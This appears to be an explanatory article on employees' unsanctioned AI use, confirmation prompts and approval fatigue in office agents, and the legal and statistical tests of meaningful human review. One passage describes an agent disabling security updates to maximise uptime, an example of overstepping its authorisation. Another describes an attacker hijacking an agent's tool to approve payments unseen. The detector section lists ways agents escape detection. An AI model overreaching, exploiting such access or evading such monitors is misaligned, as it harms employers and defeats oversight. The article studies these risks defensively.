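# Unsanctioned employee use of AI tools and the design of meaningful human review

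## How are confirmation prompts, human review and unsanctioned AI use connected?

Unsanctioned AI use, or shadow AI, is the use of AI tools, accounts or agents for work without the employer's approval. It is the newest form of shadow IT, the use of software that the IT department never cleared. Approved AI tools commonly include human review as a safeguard, requiring a person to confirm a step before the software sends an email or changes a record. The argument connecting the two is that too many confirmation requests gradually weaken review inside the approved tool and may lead employees to do some of their work outside it.

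### Chatbots, agents and actions

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) distinguishes chatbots, which answer, from AI agents, which act. A chatbot returns text in response to typed questions, and the person decides whether to paste it into an email, correct it or throw it away. An agent can also send the email, delete a file or buy something. It works in a loop. Software turns the language model's output into an action, a tool such as a browser or a mail program executes it, and the result goes back to the model, which produces the next action. One sentence from the user can set off dozens of rounds.

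Agents' ability to act creates new risks. In joint guidance from May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK imagine an organisation that lets an agent handle procurement approvals and vendor emails. To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, mailboxes and contracts. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, and changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent did everything. The agencies also give an example with no attacker, in which an agent with the goal of maximising a system's uptime might turn off security updates to avoid restarts. That would be overreach, an action that goes beyond what the user asked for or authorised.

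### What a confirmation prompt looks like

A confirmation prompt requires a person to allow or deny one proposed action before it runs. Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, the guide to the French company's office agent, describes a typical version. The agent stops before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in a connected service, and the user clicks "Continue" (this action, once), "Always allow" (this function, for the rest of the session) or "Decline". Mistral treats looking things up as lower risk and usually safe to approve in advance. It tells users to check the recipients, subject, content and destination before they click, and warns that it may be too late to use the stop button once an action has reached the outside system.

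Other makers use a similar design. In Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's office agent, the button is labelled with the action (Send, Post, Create), and for an email the user sees a preview of the text. An arrow beside the button opens a "Don't ask again" option, which covers similar actions in the same conversation. OpenAI's settings for apps connected to ChatGPT range from "Always ask", which requires permission even for reading, to "Allow all actions".

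"Always allow" is a standing rule, meaning a permission (allow, ask or never) set in advance for a whole class of actions. Two other methods cut the number of prompts more drastically. In automated review, a model instead of a person judges each proposed action and allows it, blocks it or escalates it. In bypass mode, the agent acts without confirmation prompts. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes both options for the company's browser agent, along with a third in which the user approves each action by hand. If the user skips all approvals, there are no automatic checks either. Anthropic keeps some actions, including purchases, off limits in every mode.

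### Two kinds of review

People use the word "review" both for approving an agent's actions when it asks and for checking its results when it has finished. Microsoft lists these as separate steps for users of Copilot Cowork.

A person answering a confirmation prompt decides whether an action may go ahead. They compare it with what the user wanted and the harm it could do, usually in seconds, many times a day, and often before they can see the rest of the task. A person reviewing a piece of work, such as a manager reading a draft contract or a doctor looking at a suggested diagnosis, decides whether it is right. Under Mistral's checklist for this stage, users check whether the facts, names, dates and numbers match the source, and whether they have read anything meant for another person from end to end. These checks can take longer than writing the document would have.

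Approving actions and reviewing drafts or recommendations also tend to fail for different reasons. With action prompts, the main causes are probably approval fatigue, in which people scrutinise prompts less as they answer more of them, and habituation, a weakening response to a stimulus that repeats without consequence. With drafts and recommendations, the cause is probably automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Automation bias can affect even the first recommendation a person reviews, before any fatigue sets in. A finding about one job is therefore weak evidence about the other unless someone shows that the same mechanism is at work. The two jobs sometimes coincide, as when a person clicks Send on an email preview and so both authorises the sending and vouches for the text.

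Either job can end in rubber-stamping, which means approving without an examination that could have changed the decision. A meaningful review, in law or in practice, requires more than the chance to say no.

### The argument, link by link

When an agent must ask before each action, the number of prompts grows with the length of the task, regardless of how dangerous the actions are. Anthropic wrote in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, an announcement about its coding agent, that the default settings required approval for every file write and every command, so a developer could not start a large task and walk away. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) go further in the Singapore Consensus, an international report on AI safety priorities. They write that it becomes impossible for people to approve each action as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of actions.

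In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic says that most confirmation prompts are likely to concern safe, routine commands. This is a guess, made while the company was arguing for its own replacement for prompts. It is plausible, though, since most of what an agent does when tidying a folder or filling in a spreadsheet is routine.

Reading a confirmation prompt takes time. Suppose that a fraction *p* of prompts are for harmful actions, that a careful reader stops a share *q* of those, and that a harmful action does damage worth *L* if it runs. Reading a prompt then prevents *p* × *q* × *L* of damage on average, and it is worth doing as long as that exceeds *c*, the value of the time spent reading. When *p* is tiny, reading is worthwhile only if *L* is large. But the employer usually bears most of *L*, while the worker, who has deadlines, experiences *c* as delay. A worker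 may therefore have sensible reasons to skim even though the employer would prefer that they read.

Approval fatigue comes on top of this calculation. Bengio and colleagues report that both Anthropic and Perplexity, another AI company, told the US standards institute NIST that this fatigue was a core vulnerability. As users get used to the prompts, they start to approve without scrutiny, and the prompts no longer work as a check.

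So people look for ways to avoid repeated approval prompts. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user who updates a project tracker through ChatGPT describes approving the same kind of low-risk change every time. The user asks OpenAI for a setting that would allow such changes permanently or for thirty minutes at a time. One user's complaint is not evidence of how people generally behave, and this user asked for a better rule when others might have looked for a way around the existing one.

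According to this argument, workers may then respond in three ways. They may approve the prompts without reading them, which makes the prompts meaningless. They may switch the prompts off inside the approved tool, through a standing rule, automated review or a bypass mode. Or they may move the work to a personal AI tool that the employer does not control. Workers can also do the job by hand or petition the IT department, but the argument rests on the assumption that many will do neither.

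None of the three ways out takes much effort. When automated review is available in Claude Code, the prompts for most shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) include an option to approve the command and switch to automated review from then on. As for the third, Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* describes the agent as available for both personal and work accounts, although the personal version is still a preview.

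The vendor, an administrator or a colleague may switch off confirmation prompts without any decision by the worker, so missing prompts are not always a sign of evasion. In current versions of Claude Code, automated review is the default for interactive sessions, so a developer who changes no settings may see few prompts. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, actions that change data require human approval by default, but an agent's author can configure this.

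### An invented example

This example and its numbers are fictional. An accounts clerk at a small wholesaler uses an agent, approved by her employer, that matches invoices to orders, updates supplier records and drafts emails. It asks her for confirmation forty times a day. Reading each prompt properly takes thirty seconds, or twenty minutes a day in total. If one request in two thousand is harmful, she would see one about every fifty working days, after nearly seventeen hours of reading.

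That request arrives when a fraudster sends an invoice in a real supplier's name with new bank details and the agent proposes to update the supplier's record. The prompt looks like the one she approved ten minutes earlier for a changed phone number.

*She approves without reading.* The fraudster's account number goes into the record. Suppose the firm's logs resemble those that Anthropic describes for Claude Cowork, its office agent, where an administrator can set up an export of events. Each permission decision is logged with the tool, the time, "accept" or "reject", and the source of the decision, and another entry records the details of the action. The firm can establish that the clerk approved the change, and when. But no field in Anthropic's list shows whether she read the request. Her one-second click is logged as "accept", just as it would be after a careful check, so a manager reading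 the log would think the control had worked.

*She has switched the prompts off.* Three weeks earlier, she chose "always allow" for changes to supplier records, thinking of phone numbers, so the new bank details go in without a prompt. The firm's records are more accurate than in the first case, because the source field distinguishes a permanent permission or a preset configuration from a temporary approval. An auditor who knows what to look for can tell that nobody reviewed this change, and an administrator may be able to forbid the setting. If she had chosen automated review instead, a model would have examined the update and might have blocked it. In a bypass mode, there would have been no check at all. These settings carry different risks, and it would be a mistake to count them all as the loss of review.

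*She has moved the work to a personal tool.* Tired of the prompts, she exports the invoices, gives them to an AI agent on her own account, and imports the finished spreadsheet into the firm's system. The firm sees only an import under her name, so it cannot tell what steps the agent took, which company now holds its suppliers' data, or whether she checked anything. She may have read every line, and her personal tool may have had its own confirmation prompts.

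How much the firm could notice depends on the tool and the machine. Canale and Soulis explain that network controls can detect text that someone pastes into a browser chatbot, as long as the employer can inspect the web traffic. An agent on a company laptop is harder to find. Its connection is encrypted, often runs through infrastructure that the AI provider shares with unrelated services, and doesn't show which program opened it. If the model runs on the laptop itself, there is no outside traffic to notice. Canale and Soulis built a detector for Windows computers that looks for such agents on the machine. By design it never reads content, so the firm would learn from a hit that an agent was there, but nothing about bank details. If she works on her own laptop at home, the firm wouldn't learn even that an agent was there.

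### What each link would need as evidence

Some of these links could hold without the others. Prompts might dull people's attention without driving anyone to a personal account, and people might use personal accounts for reasons unrelated to prompts.

Counting prompts per person per day would show how frequent they are, and independently judging each proposed action would show whether it is harmless. A high approval rate would not show that the actions are harmless, because it could also result from people approving prompts without reading them.

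To show that repeated prompts make people read less, researchers would have to measure attention directly, for instance through viewing time, eye movements or questions about the prompt's content. They would also need to follow the same people over many prompts of similar difficulty, because practice may make people read faster without making them careless.

Experiments with planted cases can measure the damage from rubber-stamping. Researchers mix known harmful actions with ordinary ones and measure the catch rate (the share of harmful actions the reviewer rejects) and the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless actions the reviewer rejects). Both are necessary because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. The same method works for the second kind of review, with wrong recommendations planted among correct ones. In that case, it helps to know how well people do without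 the machine.

Product logs could show whether people switch off confirmation prompts in their settings after seeing several in a row. A trial that randomly gave some users more prompts than others would be better, because heavy users both see more prompts and know the settings menu.

The move to personal tools is the hardest link to test, because employees who switch drop out of the employer's logs. Surveys can reach them, though they may not admit what they do. Survey results suggest that unsanctioned use is common, but they don't show that prompts cause it. A worker may prefer a personal tool because it is better or more familiar, or because the employer offers nothing. Finding more unsanctioned use at stricter firms wouldn't settle the matter either, since a firm may have become strict after discovering the problem. A convincing test would change the number of prompts at some workplaces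 but not others, and measure personal AI use at both before and after the change.

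## How common is unsanctioned AI use, and what harm does it do?

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 put the share of workers who use AI without their employer's approval anywhere from about a fifth to two thirds, and looser estimates reach four fifths. Much of the spread comes from how the question is worded and who is included in the percentage. There is good evidence that workers put confidential data into public AI tools, but much weaker evidence on what this costs their employers.

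### What the surveys asked

Employees can use unapproved AI tools without breaking any rule, because their employer may never have made one. In 1Password's *The Access-Trust Gap* (2025), 27% of employees had used AI applications that their company had neither bought nor approved. A survey by the news site Cybernews found that 59% used tools without formal approval, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*. Only 10% of all respondents to the Cybernews survey said that their employer strictly prohibited such use, while 23% reported no official policy, 16% did not know whether there was one, and 16% said that their employer actively encouraged unapproved tools.

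In PagerDuty's *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026), 66% of people who had ever used AI for work had done so while believing that company policy did not allow it. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), 44% of employees who use AI admitted to using it in ways that broke policies or guidelines. The second figure includes misuse of an approved tool, such as giving it customer records that the policy excludes, but leaves out the use of unapproved tools at firms with no policy. Only about two in five employees in that study knew of a policy or guidance on generative AI.

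According to Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*, the computer maker Lenovo found that 20% to 33% of workers use AI that their IT department neither influences nor governs. This would presumably include a sales team whose director pays for its own AI subscription, even though a manager had approved it. The IT company TrustedTech reported separate figures for decision-makers and for the employees below them, but Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* gives these figures without the survey question.

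The samples differ too. Gillespie and colleagues surveyed 48,000 people, not all of whom were employed. Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* puts the number of workers at more than 32,000, and the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* dates the survey to the winter of 2024–25.

| Survey | Respondents | Date | Behaviour counted | Share |
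|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | Workers in 47 countries who use AI | November 2024 to January 2025 | Used AI in ways that contravene policies or guidelines | 44% |
| 1Password | 5,200 desk workers in six countries | Published October 2025 | Used AI apps that the company had not bought or approved | 27% |
| Cybernews, in the Journal of Accountancy | More than 1,000 US employees | 2025 | Use AI tools without formal approval | 59% |
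| Lenovo, in Help Net Security | 6,000 full-time employees of large organisations worldwide | 2026 | Use AI outside IT's influence and governance | 20% to 33% |
| TrustedTech, in Help Net Security | US and UK employees | 2026 | Use "shadow AI" | 65% of decision-makers, 31% of others |
| PagerDuty | Those who had used AI for work, among 1,250 non-IT office staff at companies with revenue of $500 million or more, in four countries | April 2026 | Used AI tools at work despite believing that policy did not allow it | 66% |

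Knowingly using a forbidden tool should be rarer than using an unapproved one, since nearly every forbidden tool is also unapproved. But PagerDuty's figure is more than double 1Password's, so wording can't be the whole explanation. PagerDuty surveyed only large companies, excluded people who had never used AI for work from its percentage, and ran its survey about half a year after 1Password published. Its respondents were also keen on AI, with 1,137 of the 1,250 having used it in their personal lives.

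A percentage can change a lot depending on whether it is a share of all employees or only of those who use AI. In Gillespie and colleagues' sample, 27% of employees never intentionally use AI at work. If the 44% who break AI rules are a share of the remaining 73%, they make up about 32% of all employees (0.73 × 0.44). The 44% also includes 13 percentage points from people who answered "rarely". Without them, and on the same assumption, about 23% of all employees break AI rules at least sometimes, which is close to 1Password's 27%, though the questions differ.

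Canale and Soulis cite a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn in which 78% of AI users brought their own AI tools to work. Since 75% of knowledge workers used generative AI, about 59% of all knowledge workers brought their own tools, and some of them may have had permission.

Figures on AI use also go out of date quickly. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of employees who use AI at work rose from 54% to 67%.

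Most of the sponsors sell something they say will fix the problem. 1Password's press release (2025) presents the findings alongside the company's product for securing unapproved apps. PagerDuty's (2026) quotes its technology chief, who wants executives to steer employees towards "proven platforms that offer governance". Pressat's *The AI approval paradox* mentions that Cybernews's results reached the press with comments from nexos.ai, which sells companies an AI platform. KPMG, a consulting firm, helped fund the study by Gillespie and colleagues, although the university team ran it independently. A commercial motive can influence which questions a sponsor asks and which answer goes into the headline. But it doesn't fully explain the spread in the results, since 1Password reported one of the smallest numbers despite having as much reason as anyone to find a large one.

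### Percentages that lose their base

*Risks of ‘Shadow AI’* correctly reports that 58% of respondents who used AI tools their employer had not approved relied on free versions, according to a survey that the security firm BlackFog commissioned in November 2025. This figure is easy to mistake for the share of all workers who use unapproved tools.

PagerDuty found that 88% of office professionals had shared work-related information with public AI tools. IT Brew misreported this as 88% who "input sensitive information into unauthorized AI tools". An employer may allow a public tool such as ChatGPT, and work-related information may be just a meeting agenda. Only 31% said that they had entered confidential company documents or strategies. PagerDuty also misreported its own headline figure of 66% in its press release, describing it as two thirds of office professionals when it is two thirds of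 those who have used AI for work.

Researchers at MIT's Project NANDA concluded that employees at more than 90% of companies regularly use personal AI tools for work, according to *The 'shadow AI economy' is booming* (Lichtenberg, 2025). They reviewed over 300 public AI initiatives, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders. The 90% figure is a share of companies, and the reported results don't show what share of employees at those companies use the tools regularly.

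### Who does it, and with what data

Both surveys that compare unsanctioned AI use by rank found more of it near the top. TrustedTech's gap is 65% to 31%. TechRadar's *Many workers are using unapproved AI tools at work* reports that Cybernews's survey found such use among 93% of executives and senior managers, 73% of managers and 62% of professionals. Executives were probably a small part of the sample of about a thousand, so the 93% is imprecise. BlackFog found a similar pattern in attitudes, with 69% of presidents and top executives putting speed ahead of privacy or security, compared with 37% of administrative staff.

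Managers also use AI more than other employees, which gives them more chances to break the rules. Gillespie and colleagues adjusted for how often people used AI and still found that high earners were more likely to break policies, though income accounted for only about 3% of the variation. Employees under 35 reported more careless or inappropriate use than their older colleagues, so managers' behavior explains only part of the misuse.

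Interviews at Australian infrastructure operators suggest that unsanctioned AI use can extend across a whole organisation. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 executives and managers at 27 communications, energy and water organisations for *From Frontier to Shadow AI*. Interviewees at 26 of the organisations described unsanctioned use as common. One admitted to preparing a technical report with unapproved tools, and others said that administrators with elevated access also used them. Some guessed that 80% or 90% of people did. The remaining organisation had blocked unapproved tools early and had observed no use since, although that doesn't rule out use on personal phones.

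Unsanctioned use by executives and administrators matters because they can usually see more confidential material than anyone else. They and other employees mostly share the ordinary content of office work. In PagerDuty's sample, 43% had put emails or other correspondence into public AI tools, 40% meeting notes, 34% customer data, 31% financial information and 23% code or technical specifications. Gillespie and colleagues found that 48% of employees who use AI had uploaded company information, such as financial, sales or customer data, to a public tool. That 48% includes the roughly 14% of employees who use AI who said they did so rarely.

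Some surveys do not distinguish between approved and unapproved tools. 1Password found that 24% of workers in North America had shared customer call notes with AI and 19% had shared employee data, but employers may have authorised much of this. BlackFog asked specifically about unsanctioned tools and found that 33% of employees had shared research or data sets with them, 27% had shared employee data such as names, pay or performance, and 23% had shared financial statements or sales figures.

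BlackFog also found that 51% had connected AI tools to other work systems without the IT department's approval. This can expose more than pasting a single contract into a chatbot, because a connected tool may be able to read a whole mailbox and keep reading it until someone revokes the connection.

### What network and device records add

Surveys depend on what people notice and will admit. 1Password suspects that its respondents undercount unapproved software because they don't think of services in a browser as apps. Software companies also add AI features, often turned on by default, to programs that employees already use, so a person may use unapproved AI without realising it. Even people who know they are using AI may not know the rules. In Gillespie and colleagues' study, 56% of AI users had used it at work without knowing whether they were allowed to. The headline percentages also don't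 distinguish someone who tried a chatbot once from someone who runs an agent all day.

If the answers to PagerDuty's survey are accurate, employers found out about a good deal of respondents' unsanctioned AI use. Of those who had used AI against what they believed was the policy, 48% said they had faced formal consequences, such as a warning.

Network logs can supply data on the volume of AI use that surveys lack. Rowe reports that the security company Zscaler counted 115 billion ChatGPT transactions in 2025, but a transaction count does not show how many people were involved or whether they had permission. Inventories of individual machines are more specific. Canale and Soulis cite a measurement of nearly 10,000 developers' working environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server, a program that gives an AI agent access to a tool or data source. Some of these servers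 were missing from the employer's central inventory. Developers use agents heavily, so the figure is a poor guide to use in an accounts department.

Canale and Soulis's own detector for Windows computers tries to find AI agents anywhere in a company. Behaviour alone is not enough to identify an agent, because software installers and administrators' scripts also stay connected to remote services and run commands. Canale and Soulis argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that has nothing to do with AI. To tell the two apart, a detector has to know what is at the other end of the connection.

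Their detector therefore runs once an hour and checks the computer's connections against a catalogue of 184 entries for AI services. It relies partly on the DNS cache, the computer's short-lived record of the internet names it has looked up. It combines the result with other traces, such as installed AI tools, their configuration files and the history of programs that have run. When it finds an agent, it shows the user a notice to acknowledge but does not block anything.

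Canale and Soulis tested the detector on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents, 3 other AI components and 9 harmless workloads, and repeated the test five times. Two simple rules based only on behaviour raised a false alarm on every harmless twin. The detector raised no false alarms on them and found each agent in most of the runs.

The detector's main weakness is timing. When an AI provider shares its delivery network with other companies, the detector can attribute a connection only while the provider's name remains in the DNS cache, which is one to five minutes. An agent that worked intermittently showed up in about one scan in three. If scans were independent and such an agent kept working all day, eight hourly scans would have about a 96% chance of catching it (1 − (2/3)⁸). The detector also misses agents that run only briefly, reach a model through an undeclared relay, or run inside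 WSL 2, the Linux environment built into Windows. Agents that run entirely in the cloud leave no trace on the laptop, and Canale and Soulis exclude them.

Canale and Soulis acknowledge that their test, which used twelve synthetic agents on one machine, is too small to predict how the detector would perform across a company. The test also doesn't measure how many workers run unapproved agents. That would require installing the detector on computers at many firms and comparing the agents it finds with those each firm has approved.

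### Leaks, breaches and their cost

In the best-known leak, Samsung found in 2023 that some of its employees had put sensitive source code into a public chatbot. The company responded by forbidding staff to use generative AI, as Canale and Soulis recount. Because the ban came afterwards, the employees may have been careless with a new tool more than defiant. The code had left the company's control, but Canale and Soulis do not mention anyone misusing it.

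Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues observed no major incidents at the 27 Australian operators and found no evidence of unsanctioned agents or of safety-critical uses. People were mostly typing questions into public chatbots. These findings are only mildly reassuring, because executives might not know about an incident or might not want to describe one to a researcher.

Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues worry about a slower harm, which they call assurance erosion. Suppose an engineer drafts a maintenance report with an unapproved chatbot. The operator's records will not show where the text came from, and after a failure, investigators may be unable to reconstruct how the engineer reached a conclusion. The operator appears to comply with its safety obligations but lacks evidence that anyone oversaw the work.

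Most writers who put a dollar cost on shadow AI cite IBM's 2025 study of data breaches. IBM studied organisations that had suffered a breach, and one in five of them reported that shadow AI was involved. Digital Journal gives $4.63 million as the average cost of such a breach, but it mistakenly applies the one-in-five figure to companies in general.

The study's most quoted number is a cost difference of $670,000, but two sources disagree about what it compares. Canale and Soulis describe it as the extra cost per breach at organisations with high levels of shadow AI. On that reading, the breach need not have involved AI. The Journal of Accountancy describes it as the difference in cost between breaches caused by shadow AI and breaches caused by sanctioned AI.

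Neither comparison would prove that shadow AI made the breaches more expensive, because firm size could explain the difference. Suppose a breach costs $6 million at a large firm and $3 million at a small one, whether or not employees use unapproved AI. If large firms make up 55% of the firms with a lot of shadow AI and 33% of the firms with little, the average breach costs $4.65 million where shadow AI is common and $3.99 million where it is rare. Firm size alone produces that $660,000 gap. The example is plausible, since PagerDuty found more unauthorised use at companies with 1,500 employees or more (72%) than at smaller ones (60%).

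Size is only one possible explanation. A firm that has lost track of its employees' AI tools may also be slow to patch its servers or notice an intruder, either of which would make a breach more expensive. Causation could also run the other way, because an expensive breach brings a longer investigation, which gives investigators more time to discover unapproved tools.

IBM also sampled only breached organisations, which leaves out every firm where people used unapproved AI without suffering a breach. The sample therefore cannot show whether unsanctioned use makes a breach more likely, which is probably what an employer most wants to know.

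## What makes a human review meaningful, and how can it be measured?

An employer who moves staff from personal AI accounts to an approved tool gains little from the tool's human review if nobody really does it. European and British regulators have dealt with this problem for years in decisions about people, such as dismissals and refused loans. They have worked out fairly well what separates a real review from a formality, but have given much less guidance on how to tell whether a reviewer is good at it.

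### The legal tests

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the organisation must provide safeguards, such as a way to get a human to intervene.

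The word "solely" could let an employer put a clerk at the end of an automated process and argue that a person had decided. European regulators tried to prevent this in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). The guidelines treat a decision as solely automated if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without actually influencing the result. Oversight has to be more than "a token gesture", so the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

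The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2023 ruling on the German credit-scoring agency SCHUFA. According to the Dutch senate's summary (Eerste Kamer, 2025), Article 22 can apply even when a person makes the final decision, if that decision depends mainly on an automatically generated probability score. A bank therefore can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on whatever the score implies.

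Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox describes this in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system of safeguards. Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

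The most detailed account of that phrase is in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
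- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The ICO wants reviewers to apply these criteria to every decision about a person. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. The review must come before the organisation applies the decision, and the organisation should keep a record of it. In one of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and an HR manager looks at the data and decides to issue a warning. Another example lacks meaningful involvement because an algorithm predicts a factory worker's productivity and sets the pay for each shift, and nobody reviews the result.

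This guidance could still change. The ICO's consultation closed in May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* dates a statutory code of practice to 2027 at the earliest. Guidance would help organisations, since the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that they implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

Under the GDPR, meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22, which gives employers a reason to claim it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead makes human oversight a duty for every high-risk system, whoever makes the final decision. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the system, which Article 14 calls automation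 bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

AI systems used for recruitment, performance evaluation, task allocation or discipline can count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. According to the National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making*, the duties for these systems will not apply until 2 December 2027. Regulators already use the Act as a guide. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) draws on Article 14 to explain what human intervention under the GDPR should achieve.

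Most confirmation prompts in an office agent fall outside all these rules, because an action like changing a supplier's phone number is not a significant decision about a person. But regulators are beginning to look at agents too. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) describes a call for evidence in which the ICO cites human approval for high-risk actions as an emerging way to control agents. The ICO accepts that prompts and approval steps may add friction for the user, but suggests that data protection law may require them anyway.

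### The Uber and Ola rulings

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether Uber's human reviewers were actually reviewing decisions. Several drivers had received notices that Uber had deactivated their accounts for fraud. They could no longer work through the app and lost significant income, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* case summary. *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that Uber told them the decision was final and they could not get their accounts back.

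Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the algorithm's findings. The lower court accepted this defence, but the appeal court looked at whether the staff had made any difference and rejected it. Fountain Court Chambers, a London barristers' chambers, quotes the appeal court's finding that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act".

In a linked case, drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company, wanted to know about the "fraud probability score" and "earning profile" that Ola kept on them, according to a WageIndicator summary of the ruling. The court treated calculating fraud scores as automated decision-making in itself, along with assigning rides and setting prices. This is similar to the SCHUFA ruling. If a score largely determines what will happen to someone, a later reviewer may have nothing left to decide.

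The Dutch regulator's €825 million fine against Uber in August 2026 is bigger news but a less useful precedent for deciding how much review is enough. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated on the case, the Dutch regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary suspensions for suspected fraud and deactivations for low ratings. Uber plans to appeal. The company says it ended these practices in 2021 and 2022 and that its current policies include human review, according to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026). Having such policies does not establish that the review would satisfy the Amsterdam court.

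### What a reviewer needs

These texts and rulings have a common core. A reviewer needs authority, competence, information, time and a real chance of changing the outcome.

The ICO's example of an HR manager, with some details added, shows what a reviewer needs. She has authority if she can withhold the warning without asking anyone. She has competence if she knows, for instance, that the clocking-in system records people as late when the card reader at the back entrance fails. She also needs information beyond the system's output, such as the fact that two of the late arrivals followed hospital appointments, and a few minutes for each case.

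Formal authority to change an outcome doesn't guarantee a real chance of changing it. The manager's authority to withhold a warning has little effect if the warning has already gone out, or if her own boss treats each withheld warning as a failure to follow the system. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* summarises an example from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions. Advisers had the authority to override a system's classifications, but heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from their organisation often prevented them from intervening effectively.

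Time is the condition that lawyers most often leave implicit. Neither the ICO's five criteria nor the Working Party's definition says how long a review should take. Yet this is probably the easiest condition to break by accident, because each new case takes up more of the reviewer's time. The Working Party gives the example of an employer that receives tens of thousands of job applications. A recruiter who spent five minutes on each of 20,000 applications would need 1,667 hours, roughly a working year. The Working Party accepts that such an employer may need to sift applications automatically, under the exception for contracts. That seems better than having a recruiter click through 20,000 recommendations and calling it human involvement, because the applicants at least keep the safeguards that come with an automated decision.

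The accounts clerk in the earlier invented example had the authority to reject the fraudster's new bank details, and possibly the competence to spot them. She lacked time, and perhaps information, since the prompt looked like the one for a changed phone number. Even with all five conditions met, she could have clicked without reading. The conditions make a good review possible, but the employer has to measure what reviewers do to learn whether one takes place.

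### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. Two reviewers each reject 30 and approve 970. The careful reviewer reads the requests and stops 9 of the 10 harmful ones. The random reviewer rejects 3% of requests by chance, so on average he stops 0.3 of the 10.

| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
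| Harmful requests rejected | 9 of 10 | 0.3 of 10 |
| Harmless requests rejected | 21 of 990 | 29.7 of 990 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 3% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.1% | 3% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 3.3 | 0 |

Both reviewers have the same approval rate, so it does not show which one is doing the job. Their catch rates differ, and the careful reviewer's false-alarm rate shows that she did not achieve her catch rate by rejecting nearly everything.

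Psychologists combine the two rates into one number, called sensitivity or d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A share of 50% becomes 0, because half the curve lies below its middle. A share of 90% becomes 1.28 and 2.1% becomes −2.03, so the careful reviewer's d′ is 1.28 − (−2.03), or about 3.3. The random reviewer has the same rate for harmful and harmless requests, so his d′ is 0.

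The formula comes from signal detection theory, a model of how people tell a signal from noise. In this model, each request gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. Impressions of harmless requests form a bell curve around a low value, and impressions of harmful requests form another bell curve of the same width around a higher value. The reviewer rejects any request that seems more suspicious than some threshold. d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. If the curves coincide, the reviewer cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones, wherever the threshold is.

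Signal detection theory measures a reviewer's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, called d′, separately from their willingness to reject requests. Someone with the careful reviewer's d′ of 3.3 but a more lenient threshold might reject only one harmless request in the batch, but would also catch only about six of the ten harmful ones. Training in recognising fraud would do little for this reviewer, who can already recognise it and needs a reason to reject more requests.

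The best threshold depends on the stakes. Suppose blocking a harmless request does one unit of damage and letting a harmful one through does 100. The careful reviewer misses one harmful request and blocks 21 harmless ones, which does 121 units of damage. If she lowered her threshold until she caught 95% of harmful requests, she would block about 49 harmless ones, but the average damage would fall to about 98 units. The random reviewer's decisions do about 1,000 units of damage, almost exactly as much as approving everything without review.

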